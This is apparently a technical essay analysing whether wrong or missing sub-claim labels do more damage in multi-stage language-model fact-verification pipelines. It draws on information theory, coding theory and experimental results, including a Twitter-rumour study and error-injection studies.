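Information theory offers another measure of the damage, channel capacity, which is the most information per symbol, in bits, that any code can get through a channel reliably. The capacity is 1 − *H*(*p*) for a channel that flips a share *p* of its bits and 1 − *p* for one that erases the same share, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). At 10%, the capacity is 0.53 bits with flips and 0.90 with erasures, and a channel would have to erase 47% of its bits to lose as much capacity as one that flips 10%.

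The difference grows over successive stages. *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026) proves that erasing a random 10% of labels loses exactly 10% of their information about any earlier question. Flipping a random 10% instead loses at least 36%, by the method in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015), which converts a stage's noise into an equivalent erasure rate. After three such stages, 73% of the information remains with erasures and at most 26% with flips.

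### Letting the first stage declare an erasure

The closest engineering counterpart to a verification pipeline is a concatenated code, which Forney (1965) introduced in *Concatenated Codes* to break decoding into manageable pieces. An inner decoder interprets each short block of the received signal, and an outer decoder combines the results, much as an aggregation rule combines labels. Forney observed that an inner decoder that always passes on its best guess discards all other information about the block, including how uncertain the guess is, so he allowed it to declare an erasure, which marks the block as unknown.

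Guruswami and Huynh-Ngoc show how much this can help against the worst pattern of bit flips. Let the inner code have minimum distance *d* and the outer code *D*. If the inner decoder always guesses, *d*/2 flipped bits in a block can make it guess wrong, and *D*/2 wrong blocks can defeat the outer decoder. The system is therefore only guaranteed to correct fewer than *Dd*/4 flips.

The inner decoder can instead erase a block with a probability that rises with the block's distance from the nearest valid one, reaching certainty at *d*/2. A block with *d*/2 flips, halfway between two valid blocks, is then erased and counts as one unit instead of two. A block is certain to count as two only if the flips turn it into a different valid block, which takes at least *d* flips. The system can therefore tolerate any number of flips below *Dd*/2, twice the previous limit.

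For random noise, the benefit is smaller. Forney worked out that the inner decoder should erase a guess when the ratio of its chance of being wrong to its chance of being right exceeds a threshold, which falls as the outer code gains redundancy. With very little redundancy, the threshold is close to 1, so the decoder should erase only guesses that are more likely wrong than right. If there are only two possible values, the best guess always has at least an even chance of being right. Forney also considered weighting each guess by its reliability. With two-valued symbols and well-chosen weights, the decoder should erase nothing.

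Forney then computed how well these schemes performed on several channels with two possible inputs. Erasures helped, but only slightly when the code had little redundancy. He concluded that they help substantially only when some guesses are more likely wrong than right, and that otherwise "only moderate returns are to be expected". The same caution applies to fact-checking, where the question about a sub-claim is often whether it is true or false.

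### When no other label can fill the gap

The argument so far depends on redundancy, and many pipelines have none. If a claim has five parts, the verifier checks each part once, and the aggregation rule is a strict "and", then the other four labels cannot replace the fifth. A missing label therefore blocks a true claim just as a wrong one does. With the earlier figures, the system accepts 77% of true claims whether the 5% of labels that fail are wrong or missing.

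Even here, the two failures affect false claims differently. A verifier that sometimes labels a false part "supported" will accept some false claims, while one that abstains on those parts will accept none, as long as the rule requires a "supported" label for every part.

Overlapping checks can restore the missing redundancy. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. One model checks each step on its own. Three more checks test whether groups of steps fit together: steps 1 to 3, steps 2 to 4, and steps 1 and 4.

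Suppose the checkers for steps 1 and 2 return "valid", those for steps 3 and 4 abstain, and the check on steps 2 to 4 times out. The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. The check on steps 1 to 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the flaw must be in step 3. The system recovers all four labels despite the three missing results.

If step 2 had also been left blank, the failed check could not have shown whether the flaw was in step 2 or step 3. When a check combines its parts with "and", passing shows that every part it covers is valid, but failing identifies the flawed part only if all the others are known to be valid.

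If the checker for step 3 in the example wrongly reports "valid" instead of abstaining, the check on steps 1 to 3 still fails, but all three steps are now labeled "valid". The rule takes any two of those labels as given and infers that the third step is flawed, so it marks each step as flawed in turn. The system can detect the contradiction but can't identify which label caused it. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik exclude confidently wrong labels from their theory, and several of their theorems don't hold as stated when such labels occur.

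Not all blanks cost the same, either. In one of their calculations, 40% of the individual checkers abstain, and a further 10% loss falls either on the group checks or on the messages between agents. In the long run, 15% of the parts stay unresolved if the group checks fail, and 33% if the messages do. (This calculation used checks based on parity, which are easier to analyse than "and".)

Overlapping labels can also share errors, as the previous section described. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model in which nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question and a shared failure occasionally raises all their error rates. To use invented figures, suppose each worker errs 10% of the time normally and 90% of the time during a shared failure, which happens in 5% of cases. Each vote is then right 86% of the time overall. If the votes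 were independent, the odds that a unanimous answer is right would be about 12 million to one. With the shared failure, they are only 19 to one, or a 95% chance.

This dependence makes both wrong and missing labels harder to repair, but it also widens the gap in damage between them. If three verifiers all rely on one page and the page is unavailable, all three return blanks and the combiner's estimate stays at 50%. If the page is false and all three give the wrong label as a result, a combiner that treats them as independent assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong answer.

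### When an abstention is a hidden vote

The second premise, that an abstention counts as no evidence, often fails because of how the aggregation rule handles it. A rule can accept a claim only if every part is supported, or accept it as long as no part is refuted. These sound similar, and they give the same verdict when every part has a definite label. With abstentions, they diverge. Take the five-part claims again, with a verifier that labels 95% of parts correctly, and let the other 5% of labels go wrong or go missing:

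| What happens to the other 5% of labels | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 77% | 4% |
| Missing, and counted as "not supported" | 77% | 0% |
| Missing, and counted as "not refuted" | 100% | 5% |

The rule can count an abstention as a vote to reject or a vote to accept. If it counts as a vote to accept, the system accepts slightly more false claims than it would if the verifier guessed wrongly at the same rate, because a wrong guess about a true part causes a rejection and an abstention never does. The rule could instead return "unverified" for the whole claim when no part is refuted but at least one is undecided. It would then accept 77% of the true claims and leave 23% open, and reject 95% of the claims with a false part and leave 5% open.

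An average can also hide the fact that an undecided label was counted as a refutation. If the evidence supports eight of ten facts, refutes one and leaves one undecided, FActScore's formula gives 0.80, the same score as if the evidence had refuted both. Leaving the undecided fact out of the count gives 8/9, or 0.89.

A default answer can have the same effect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that splits scientific claims into minimal conditions, audits each one against evidence and abstains when it is too uncertain. When the researchers switched off the audit as a test, the decision rule used a fixed default that matched the most common or null label. The paper warns against reading the resulting scores as a sign of good reasoning, because they reflected this default and abstentions that removed errors.

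If the combiner is a language model, nobody has set how much weight an "unverified" label gets, so the model might ignore the label or treat it as a reason for suspicion. Akhter and colleagues use such a combiner. Their sub-claims can have three labels but their whole claims only two, and they acknowledge that this mismatch can obscure how an abstention should affect the verdict.

### When abstention is itself evidence

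A rule that adds zero for an abstention may still give it the wrong weight, because verifiers may abstain more often on correct parts than on incorrect ones, or the reverse. The calculation showing that random blanks lose only their own share of the information assumes that blanks are unrelated to whether a part is correct.

In *AutoRefine* (2026), researchers randomly flipped 25% of the pass and fail labels on code changes and had a language model set aside the labels it judged unreliable. Where failures could not be seen from the code change alone, the model set aside 19 of the 21 labels wrongly flipped to "fail", but also 20 of the 27 correct "fail" labels. The share of wrong labels dropped from 25.2% to 14.0%, no better than a rule that discards every "fail" label. The model also kept 10 of 11 failing changes labelled "pass". This lean was deliberate, since the researchers prompted the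 model to favour keeping good changes.

The model was better at telling wrong labels from correct ones where defects were often visible. It set aside 13 of 24 labels wrongly flipped to "fail" and only 16 of 73 correct "fail" labels. But the share of wrong labels fell only from 24.9% to 20.4%.

If a combiner treated these blanks as neutral, its evidence would underrepresent failures. It could do better by treating each blank as a weak "false" label. Suppose a verifier abstains on 60% of false parts and 20% of true ones. If a part starts with even odds of being true, an abstention makes it three times as likely to be false as true, so the combiner should lower the chance that it is true from 50% to 25%. This calculation requires the verifier's abstention rates on true and false parts, which have to be measured on test data with known answers.

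### When something later catches the error

A wrong label does less damage if the pipeline checks it again. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that breaks a long task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one leads by *k* votes. According to the paper's calculations, the system can probably finish a million steps without an error for practical values of *k*, even when nearly one sample in ten is wrong.

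The log-odds make this less surprising. If there are two possible answers and each sample is independent and 90% reliable, a lead of *k* votes adds about 2.2*k* to the log-odds that the leading answer is right. The wrong answer reaches a lead of *k* first with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ). At *k* = 8, that is about one step in 43 million, so a million steps would all be right about 98% of the time.

Compared with a right sample, a wrong one in this system sets the count back by two and a blank sets it back by one, so a wrong sample still does twice as much damage. But the damage is now a few extra samples instead of a wrong verdict. This again assumes that the samples' errors are independent.

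A blank also marks where the pipeline should search again. If a pipeline searches further only on parts marked "unverified", it will never revisit a part that the verifier wrongly marked "supported".

### Why an ideal combiner never gains from abstention

The remaining premise is that the next stage weights each label by an assumed reliability, which was 90% in the examples so far. Suppose one of three labels is only 60% reliable and contradicts the other two, which are 90% reliable and correct. If the combiner uses the true 60%, it gives the weak label a weight of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4, and its confidence in the correct answer falls from 0.988 to 0.982. If it uses 90% instead, its confidence falls to 0.90. Most of the damage therefore comes from overestimating the label's reliability.

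*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to groups of language models. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise or merging categories, without any further information about the truth. Under the theorem, a decision-maker who uses probabilities correctly can never expect to do better with the garbled signal than with the original, whatever the decision. Replacing doubtful "supported" and "refuted" labels with "unverified" merges categories, so it is a garbling.

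*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a short proof of a similar result. Anyone who has the original labels can merge them and then apply the best rule for the merged version, so having the originals can't make the best achievable result worse.

The loss from discarding labels depends on how reliable they were. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) recounts that, under a logarithmic score, the loss from passing on a reduced message equals the information about the answer that the message leaves out. Starting from even odds with no other evidence, discarding a 60% reliable label loses 0.03 bits and discarding a 90% reliable one loses 0.53 bits. An ideal combiner therefore loses almost nothing when labelers abstain instead of passing on near-guesses, but abstaining never improves its result.

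This result applies only if the combiner knows how reliable each individual label is. Consider a verifier whose labels are 99% reliable on half of all parts and 55% reliable on the other half. Its average reliability is 77%. The information that reaches the combiner depends on what the verifier passes on:

| What the verifier passes on | Information per part (bits) |
|---|---|
| A label every time, with no sign of confidence | 0.22 |
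| A label on the easy half, an abstention on the rest | 0.46 |
| A label every time, with its true reliability | 0.46 |

The second and third rows differ by less than 0.004 bits. So abstention can be much better than a bare label, because it shows the combiner which labels to trust, and slightly worse than a label with an accurate confidence figure. Forney's erasures help for the same reason, since they carry some information about how uncertain the inner decoder's output is.

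Real combiners are not ideal. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues combine several models by multiplying their probabilities, which is exact only if the models' information is independent. Otherwise the result is overconfident, though in their tests performance changed gradually and did not collapse.

Language models may also fail to use the information they receive. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes messages that contain everything an ideal reader would need from messages that the receiving model can use. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that language models can have difficulty using even complete messages. Attaching "60% reliable" to a label therefore doesn't guarantee that the next model will give it a weight of 0.4.

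### How reliable a label has to be

If the combiner can't be relied on to discount weak labels, the verifier has to decide which ones to withhold. We can calculate the break-even point for a combiner that starts from even odds and treats every label as 90% reliable. Let *q* be the true reliability of the labels in question, and score the combiner by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, which penalizes confident errors heavily.

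If the verifier abstains, the combiner stays at 50% and scores ln 0.5. If the verifier gives the label, the combiner puts 0.9 on the correct answer with probability *q* and 0.1 on it otherwise. Giving the label is better when

*q* ln 0.9 + (1 − *q*) ln 0.1 > ln 0.5

which simplifies to *q* > ln 5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.73. A label that the combiner treats as 90% reliable is therefore worth giving only if it is right more than about 73% of the time. If the combiner assumes a reliability of *c*, the break-even point is −ln(2(1 − *c*)) / ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)):

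| Reliability the combiner assumes | Reliability the label needs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 85% |

Some overconfidence is tolerable. A label that is right 80% of the time still helps a combiner that treats it as 90% reliable, though less than it would help one that used the correct figure. But as the assumed reliability approaches 100%, the actual reliability a label needs in order to help also approaches 100%. Logical rules such as "and" are an extreme case, because they treat every label as certain.

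The 73% threshold applies to the labels that the verifier would otherwise withhold, so the verifier's average reliability can be misleading. The verifier in the earlier example is right 77% of the time overall, which is above the threshold, but it should still abstain on the half of its labels that are only 55% reliable.

The threshold also depends on the other evidence and on the score. If two independent labels that really are 90% reliable already agree, a further label has to be right about 77% of the time to be better than no label. Under a squared-error score, which penalizes confident mistakes less, the original threshold falls from 73% to 70%.

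If only the final verdict's accuracy matters, and the combiner takes an equal-weight vote and breaks ties with a coin toss, the threshold can be much higher or lower. A label added to a single 90% reliable one can only turn a verdict into a tie, so it must be more than 90% reliable to help. A label added to two such labels matters only when they disagree, and then any reliability above 50% helps. The threshold would move again if false acceptance and false rejection were not equally harmful.

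## What happened when predicted labels replaced correct ones

The argument that a blank is better than a wrong label depends on assumptions about the combiner, so it needs testing in a working pipeline. Akhter and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, measuring how well one model judged whole claims when given correct labels for the sub-claims, a verifier's predicted labels, or no labels. They conclude that abstention spreads less error than confident mistakes, which may well be right, but their results support it only weakly.

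### The experiment

Akhter and colleagues took Twitter rumours from five news events and used verb and sentence counts to select those complex enough to be worth splitting. GPT-3.5 split each post into short statements, which the researchers checked by hand. This produced 399 claims with 1,169 sub-claims. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event, so later reporting could not reveal the answer.

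Three doctoral students labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences that justified each label. They used "unverified" when the articles contained no evidence or contradicted one another. On 300 sub-claims that more than one student labelled, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open-weight language model, then judged each whole claim true or false. It received the evidence in one of two forms. With matched evidence, each sub-claim came with only the sentences that the students had highlighted for it. With repeated evidence, a copy of the full evidence for the claim followed each sub-claim.

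These are the macro-F1 scores for the final verdicts, with the standard deviation across runs. Without any splitting, the model scored 0.564.

| Labels given for the sub-claims | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (oracle) | 0.627 ± 0.010 | 0.587 ± 0.013 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 ± 0.036 | 0.434 ± 0.044 |
| Predicted by a graph network | 0.584 ± 0.120 | 0.442 ± 0.049 |
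| None | 0.549 ± 0.005 | 0.581 ± 0.006 |

With correct labels and matched evidence, splitting claims raised the score by 0.063 and corrected about two errors for every new one it introduced. When the evidence was repeated instead, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. Even the best combination left many verdicts wrong, partly because some claims, like the Germanwings post, have verdicts that don't follow simply from their parts.

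Predicted labels lowered the score by 0.030 to 0.043 when the evidence was matched and by about 0.15 when the evidence was repeated. With repeated evidence, the score fell well below the score without splitting. Balanced accuracy in those runs was 44%, no better than choosing true or false at random.

### Why the evidence mattered so much

Akhter and colleagues attribute the difference to evidence alignment, or how closely each sub-claim is paired with the text that bears on it. This is plausible. If the combiner receives "the jet was carrying 148 people", a label of "true", and a single sentence reporting 144 passengers and six crew, it can easily detect that the label is wrong. If the same sentence appears deep within several copies of a long text, the label is the easiest input to use.

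But the matched evidence also contains part of the answer. The students chose those sentences to justify the correct labels, so a wrong prediction often appears next to the sentence that shows it is wrong. A deployed pipeline doesn't have these sentences picked out for it, and neither did the verifiers in this experiment, which had to label each sub-claim from the full evidence. The mild losses in the matched column therefore show the effect of faulty labels when evidence selection is close to ideal.

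The two conditions differed in other ways too. The published prompt for matched evidence includes a warning not to trust the labels blindly. The prompt for repeated evidence includes an instruction to treat the sub-claims as hypotheses, but no warning about the labels. If the runs with predicted labels used these prompts, the missing warning may explain some of the collapse. The researchers also cut off repeated-evidence inputs at 40,960 tokens (word fragments), which could have removed sub-claims or evidence from the longest cases.

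They also tried splitting claims, with repeated evidence and no labels, on two other datasets. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference too small to mean much. Neither dataset has sub-claim labels or matched evidence, so these results can't show what wrong labels do or whether better alignment would have helped.

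### The two labellers

The predicted labels came from two very different verifiers. Qwen3-14B labelled the sub-claims without any training on the task. The graph network, a much smaller model, learned from labelled examples and represents a Twitter thread and its news articles as two linked networks. Their results on the sub-claims were:

| | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
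| Parts labelled unverified | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| Parts labelled refuted | 24.2% | 5.4% |
| Recall on refuted parts | 0.314 | 0.039 |
| Precision of "refuted" labels | 0.276 | 0.154 |
| Definite labels on parts that were true or false | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of those definite labels | 0.646 | 0.625 |

Akhter and colleagues describe the network's frequent abstention as a safety mechanism that also misses important refutations. The rates make it possible to work out how the trade went. They fit a test set of 240 sub-claims, of which 168 were true or false:

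| The 168 parts that were true or false | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 93 | 70 |
| Labelled wrongly | 51 | 42 |
| Left unverified | 24 | 56 |

The network gave nine fewer wrong labels than Qwen, but also 23 fewer right ones. The log-odds calculation subtracts wrong labels from right ones, which gives 42 for Qwen and 28 for the network, so by that measure the network's extra caution did more harm than good.

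The rates imply that 51 of the 168 parts were false. The network labelled two of them false and at least 31 true, and abstained on at most 18. Its main weakness was therefore accepting false parts as true, which abstention is supposed to prevent.

Of the 72 parts that the students had left unverified, Qwen also gave definite labels to 58 and the network to 44. The accuracy figures of 0.646 and 0.625 exclude these labels. If they count as errors, fewer than half of each verifier's definite labels were right.

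These calculations depend on published figures that don't entirely agree. According to the paper's description of the test set, 8.7% of the parts are false, but the precision and recall figures imply about 21%. The same counts imply macro-F1 scores of about 38% and 31%, well below the reported 56.9% and 45.8%. Different test splits might explain these discrepancies. The share of false parts matters because Akhter and colleagues describe Qwen as biased towards refutation. If 8.7% of the parts were false, Qwen used "refuted" almost three times as often as it should have, but if 21% were, it used the label only slightly too often.

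### Did abstention limit the damage?

Two results support it. First, the graph network's macro-F1 for labelling was 11 points lower than Qwen's, but its labels led to final scores that were only 0.012 lower with matched evidence and 0.008 higher with repeated evidence. So label quality, as measured by macro-F1, did not predict the quality of the verdicts. Second, with repeated evidence, the combiner scored 0.581 without labels, compared with 0.434 with Qwen's labels and 0.442 with the graph network's.

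With matched evidence, however, the result was reversed. Leaving out the labels gave the lowest score in that column, 0.549, below both sets of predicted labels. Compared with using correct labels, removing them all lowered the score by 0.078, while replacing them with Qwen's predictions lowered it by 0.030. So wrong labels do not always seem to do more damage than no labels. The ranking depends partly on the measure, though, because balanced accuracy was 62.2% without labels, 64.3% with Qwen's and 59.6% with the network's. Leaving out every label also differs slightly from abstaining on some parts, because an explicit "unverified" may itself influence the combiner.

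The comparison between the labellers is also very noisy. The network's score with matched evidence had a standard deviation of 0.120 across runs, about ten times the difference between the two labellers.

Some of this noise probably comes from a small sample. According to the paper's data description, the oracle and no-label results used the full dataset, while the predicted-label results used only the test split. The published percentages fit a split of 78 claims. Excluding the 23 unverified ones leaves 39 true claims and 16 false ones, compared with 274 claims in the full dataset. Changing the verdict on one false claim would move balanced accuracy by three points. The study's best evidence for abstention is the difference between 0.581 without labels and 0.434 with Qwen's labels, but these two scores seem to come from different sets of claims.

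Even a clear difference between the labellers would be hard to interpret, because they differ in architecture, training and the mistakes they make, as well as in how often they abstain. A test of abstention alone would use one labeller and change only whether it may answer "unverified".

Akhter and colleagues excluded the 31% of claims whose correct label was unverified and made the combiner choose between true and false on the rest, so the final verdict could never be "unverified". A pipeline that could return an unresolved verdict when a part was unresolved might benefit more from abstention, though it would also leave more claims undecided.

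They link their results to *Mitigating error propagation in multi-hop fact verification with logic reasoning* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which they cite as showing that errors in intermediate steps compound. The parallel is loose because multi-hop steps can depend on one another, as in the *Interstellar* example, whereas here the verifiers labelled each sub-claim separately and errors combined only in the final verdict.

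### When the parts lose their meaning

Good evidence doesn't help much if the parts no longer mean what the claim meant. *The Warrant Gap* tests a rigid form of splitting in which a language model sorts each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then looks for evidence on each element separately. One of its datasets, FEVER, pairs short claims with a single sentence that human annotators had selected, so retrieval errors play no part. These are the accuracies on 1,000 FEVER claims, in per cent:

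| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Who, what, when and so on | 64.6 | 61.1 |
| The same, then checked against the whole claim | 84.5 | 78.7 |
| Atomic facts | 87.2 | 93.3 |

The rigid method lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 27.6 points, but splitting the claims into atomic facts, which adapts to how much each claim contains, raised it. The loss therefore came from the fixed categories rather than from splitting itself. An element such as a date or a place is often too vague to judge alone, and the aggregation rule passes the resulting errors on to the verdict. Checking the evidence against the whole claim again recovered about half of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the rigid method had done worse than no splitting.

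*The Warrant Gap* also comes close to comparing results with and without abstention. A language model reviewed the same set of verdicts under two rules. The first allowed it only to raise a verdict to "supported", while the second also allowed it to lower a doubtful "supported" to "not enough information". On 5PILS, a dataset in which each claim comes with several retrieved documents, the second rule reduced the accuracy of a pipeline built on Llama3.1-8B from 71.5% to 68.0%, but raised that of one built on Gemma2-9B from 71.0% to 77.0%. In both pipelines, it increased the share of "supported" verdicts that cited evidence implying the claim. These were final verdicts, so no later step could resolve the abstentions.

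### Injecting errors directly

A better way to compare wrong and missing information is to corrupt correct information in one run and delete it in another. No published study appears to have done this with sub-claim labels, corrupting and deleting them at the same rate, but three studies from 2026 have done it with other kinds of intermediate information.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) changed or removed one number in the written reasoning for a school-level maths problem and had a small model continue. When the number came early, the model reached the correct answer 18.6% of the time with a wrong value and 41.6% with a missing one. These rates were 22.5% and 77.5% for a number in the middle, and 34.5% and 97.9% for one near the end. The model pointed out the wrong value in only 34% of cases, although it could have checked the value against the problem.

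Madiraju argues that models check their material mainly when something they need is missing. In one example, a question about a person's total earnings included only the fact that he was born in Ohio, and the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead included an invented price of $3, the model multiplied by it without comment. The person asking may be entitled to stipulate a price, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. In a pipeline, though, the same behavior would lead a model to use a wrong label as readily as a right one. The comparison of wrong and missing numbers used only one model, Gemma-4-E2B, so its result may not hold for stronger models.

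The results were less consistent in a pipeline of four separate stages. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a wrong intermediate result in the output of the first stage and measured accuracy on 120 arithmetic problems. They then replaced the faulty message with one that carried no information, either a single line or filler text as long as the original. All the later stages could see the original problem. The table gives the change in accuracy from replacing the wrong message with the blank one, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

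| Model | One-line blank | Blank of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −2.5 (−14.2 to 9.2) | −19.2 (−30.8 to −6.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 (−5.0 to 16.7) | 2.5 (−8.3 to 13.3) |
| Phi-4 | 20.8 (11.7 to 30.0) | 24.2 (15.0 to 33.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 (4.2 to 21.7) | 5.8 (−3.3 to 15.0) |

Phi-4 did clearly better with a blank than with a wrong message, but Qwen3-14B did clearly worse with a blank of equal length. Qwen3-14B also judged the claims in the rumour experiment, though here its reasoning mode was turned off. Bu and colleagues prefer the equal-length comparison because a short message also leaves the model less to read, and they conclude that removing content does harm of its own.

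But Qwen3-14B scored 17 points higher with the one-line blank than with the long filler, and the blank contained no more information. The filler itself may therefore have done some harm. An "unverified" label is a single word, so the one-line blank seems the closer parallel to abstention. On that comparison, a blank was clearly better for two models and not clearly different for the other two.

Access to the original problem had a larger and more consistent effect. Qwen3-14B solved 21% of the problems after the planted error when each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 60% when the later stages could also see the problem. All four models improved, by 23 to 39 percentage points. When Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, keeping the input about as long, most of the improvement disappeared. Passing on the earlier stages' outputs without the problem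 did not have the same effect, since those outputs contained the error. This fits the rumour results, where wrong labels did much less damage when the combiner had a manageable piece of evidence to check them against.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested the effect of wrong labels on examples in a prompt. The model, Jev, chooses from a list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message, and does better when the prompt contains similar messages with their correct labels. Bodner took 1,057 items, each with three correct examples, and either deleted some of the examples or gave them wrong labels. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deletion did. When several examples were mislabelled, giving them all the same wrong label lowered accuracy by a further 13.2 points compared with giving them different ones. Similar damage can be expected when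 several verifiers share a mistake.

Deleting examples also lowered the score, however, and removing the last correct example lowered it by 10.1 points more than removing the second. Bodner therefore recommends dropping examples that a person has judged doubtful. Having the model choose, by removing examples whose labels differed from its own, did not help. A verifier that chooses when to abstain could have the same problem, since it may be unable to detect which of its labels are wrong.

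### The missing test

*Sherlock* (2025) describes a procedure that would suit sub-claim labels. It runs a pipeline normally, then replaces one stage's output with a faulty version, reruns the later stages and measures the change in final accuracy. The models run at temperature 0, which removes most of their random variation. The average change over many faults shows how much the pipeline depends on that stage.

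On the rumour data, the test would start from the correct labels and randomly select 10%, 20% or 30% of the sub-claims. One run would reverse the labels on those sub-claims, another would replace them with "unverified", and a third would omit them. Every run would use the same claims, evidence, prompt and combiner, and the combiner would be able to return "unverified". The results would show how many missing labels do as much damage as one wrong label. The simple theory predicts two. Labelling a false sub-claim true and labelling a true one false would need separate runs because their effects can differ so much.

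The rumour dataset is too small for the test. It has only 274 claims with a true or false verdict. If two runs gave different verdicts on 20% of the claims, detecting a five-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 620 claims.

Random errors would still be easier to handle than real ones, which tend to fall on the hardest parts and affect several parts at once. A second version could therefore use one verifier's own predictions and replace its least confident labels with "unverified" a few at a time. This would remove correct labels along with wrong ones, as abstention does in practice, and show at what point, if any, the final verdicts stopped improving.

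## Verifiers that lean towards one answer

In the rumour experiment, the two labellers were about equally accurate when they gave a definite label, but one abstained more than twice as often as the other and hardly ever refuted anything. Label bias is a verifier's systematic tendency towards one label whatever the evidence. Akhter and colleagues suggest that developers may need to tune a verifier's label bias as well as raise its F1 score. Two verifiers with the same accuracy can have opposite biases, and pipelines built on them then behave very differently.

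### How bias differs from other faults

Suppose a verifier mislabels 10% of true parts and 10% of false ones. Given 50 of each, it will label about five true parts "refuted" and about five false ones "supported", so the share labelled "supported" stays near 50%. Random errors partly cancel in an average such as FActScore's, but not under a strict "and", which requires every part to be supported. A biased verifier's errors mostly go in the same direction, so checking more parts doesn't average them out.

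A verifier can have a small overall bias and still make many errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these partly cancelled, so the estimated rate moved by only four percentage points.

Bias also differs from miscalibration, which is a mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy. A verifier that labels too many false parts as supported is biased, but if it reports low confidence whenever it does so, that confidence can still be used to flag possible errors.

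A verifier can give one label most of the time without being biased. If 80% of the parts are true, it should label about 80% of them "supported". The share of parts that deserve a label is that label's base rate. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), ten language models answered a yes-or-no question about implicit legal citations in French court decisions. The correct answer was "yes" in 44% of cases, but the models' rates of "yes" ranged from 22% to 96%. The researchers used another model to select difficult cases, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary ones.

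A verifier that favors one answer can seem accurate when that answer is also the most common in the data. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) describes a model that reviewed earlier labels of social media posts and tended to change them to "neutral". This helped on a dataset in which 80.5% of the posts were neutral, but accuracy on the other posts there fell, and on one of the other datasets the reviews did more harm than good.

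With three labels, a verifier can lean in two separate ways. The table takes the invented verifier from the opening section and names each kind of mistake:

| Correct label | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted | Labelled unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (60) | 50 | 2, false rejection | 8, needless abstention |
| Refuted (20) | 8, false acceptance | 8 | 4, needless abstention |
| Unverified (20) | 6, unjustified support | 2, unjustified refutation | 12 |

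A verifier can lean towards committing or abstaining. This one abstained on 12 of the 80 parts that had a definite answer (15%) and committed on 8 of the 20 that didn't (40%), so it leans towards committing. Its totals alone would suggest the opposite, since it labelled 24 parts "unverified" when only 20 lacked a definite answer. A verifier can also lean towards affirming or refuting. This one supported 40% of the false parts and refuted only 3% of the true ones, so it leans strongly towards affirming.

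Qiu and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, before they trained it. The model labelled 9.3% of claims "refuted", when the correct share was 22.6%, and 45.3% "not enough information", when the correct share was 34.5%. It correctly labelled 96% of the cases where human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was insufficient, partly because it used that label so often.

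Such measurements need the verifier's own labels, before any later rule changes them, as the cancelled verdicts in Pavlíček and colleagues' pipeline showed.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose 80% of all parts are true. Verifier A passes almost everything, while verifier B is much stricter:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True parts passed | 98% | 85% |
| False parts caught | 40% | 90% |
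| Accuracy | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 87.5% |
| True four-part claims accepted under "and" | 92% | 52% |
| Four-part claims with one false part accepted under "and" | 56% | 6% |

Verifiers A and B have nearly the same accuracy because only a fifth of the parts are false. But a pipeline using A accepts more than half of the claims that contain a false part, while one using B rejects almost half of the true claims.

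Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a verifier's skill from its bias. It treats the verifier as having a level of suspicion about each part and refuting those above a cut-off. Let *H* be the share of false parts it refutes, *FA* the share of true parts it refutes, and *z* the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

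*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*))

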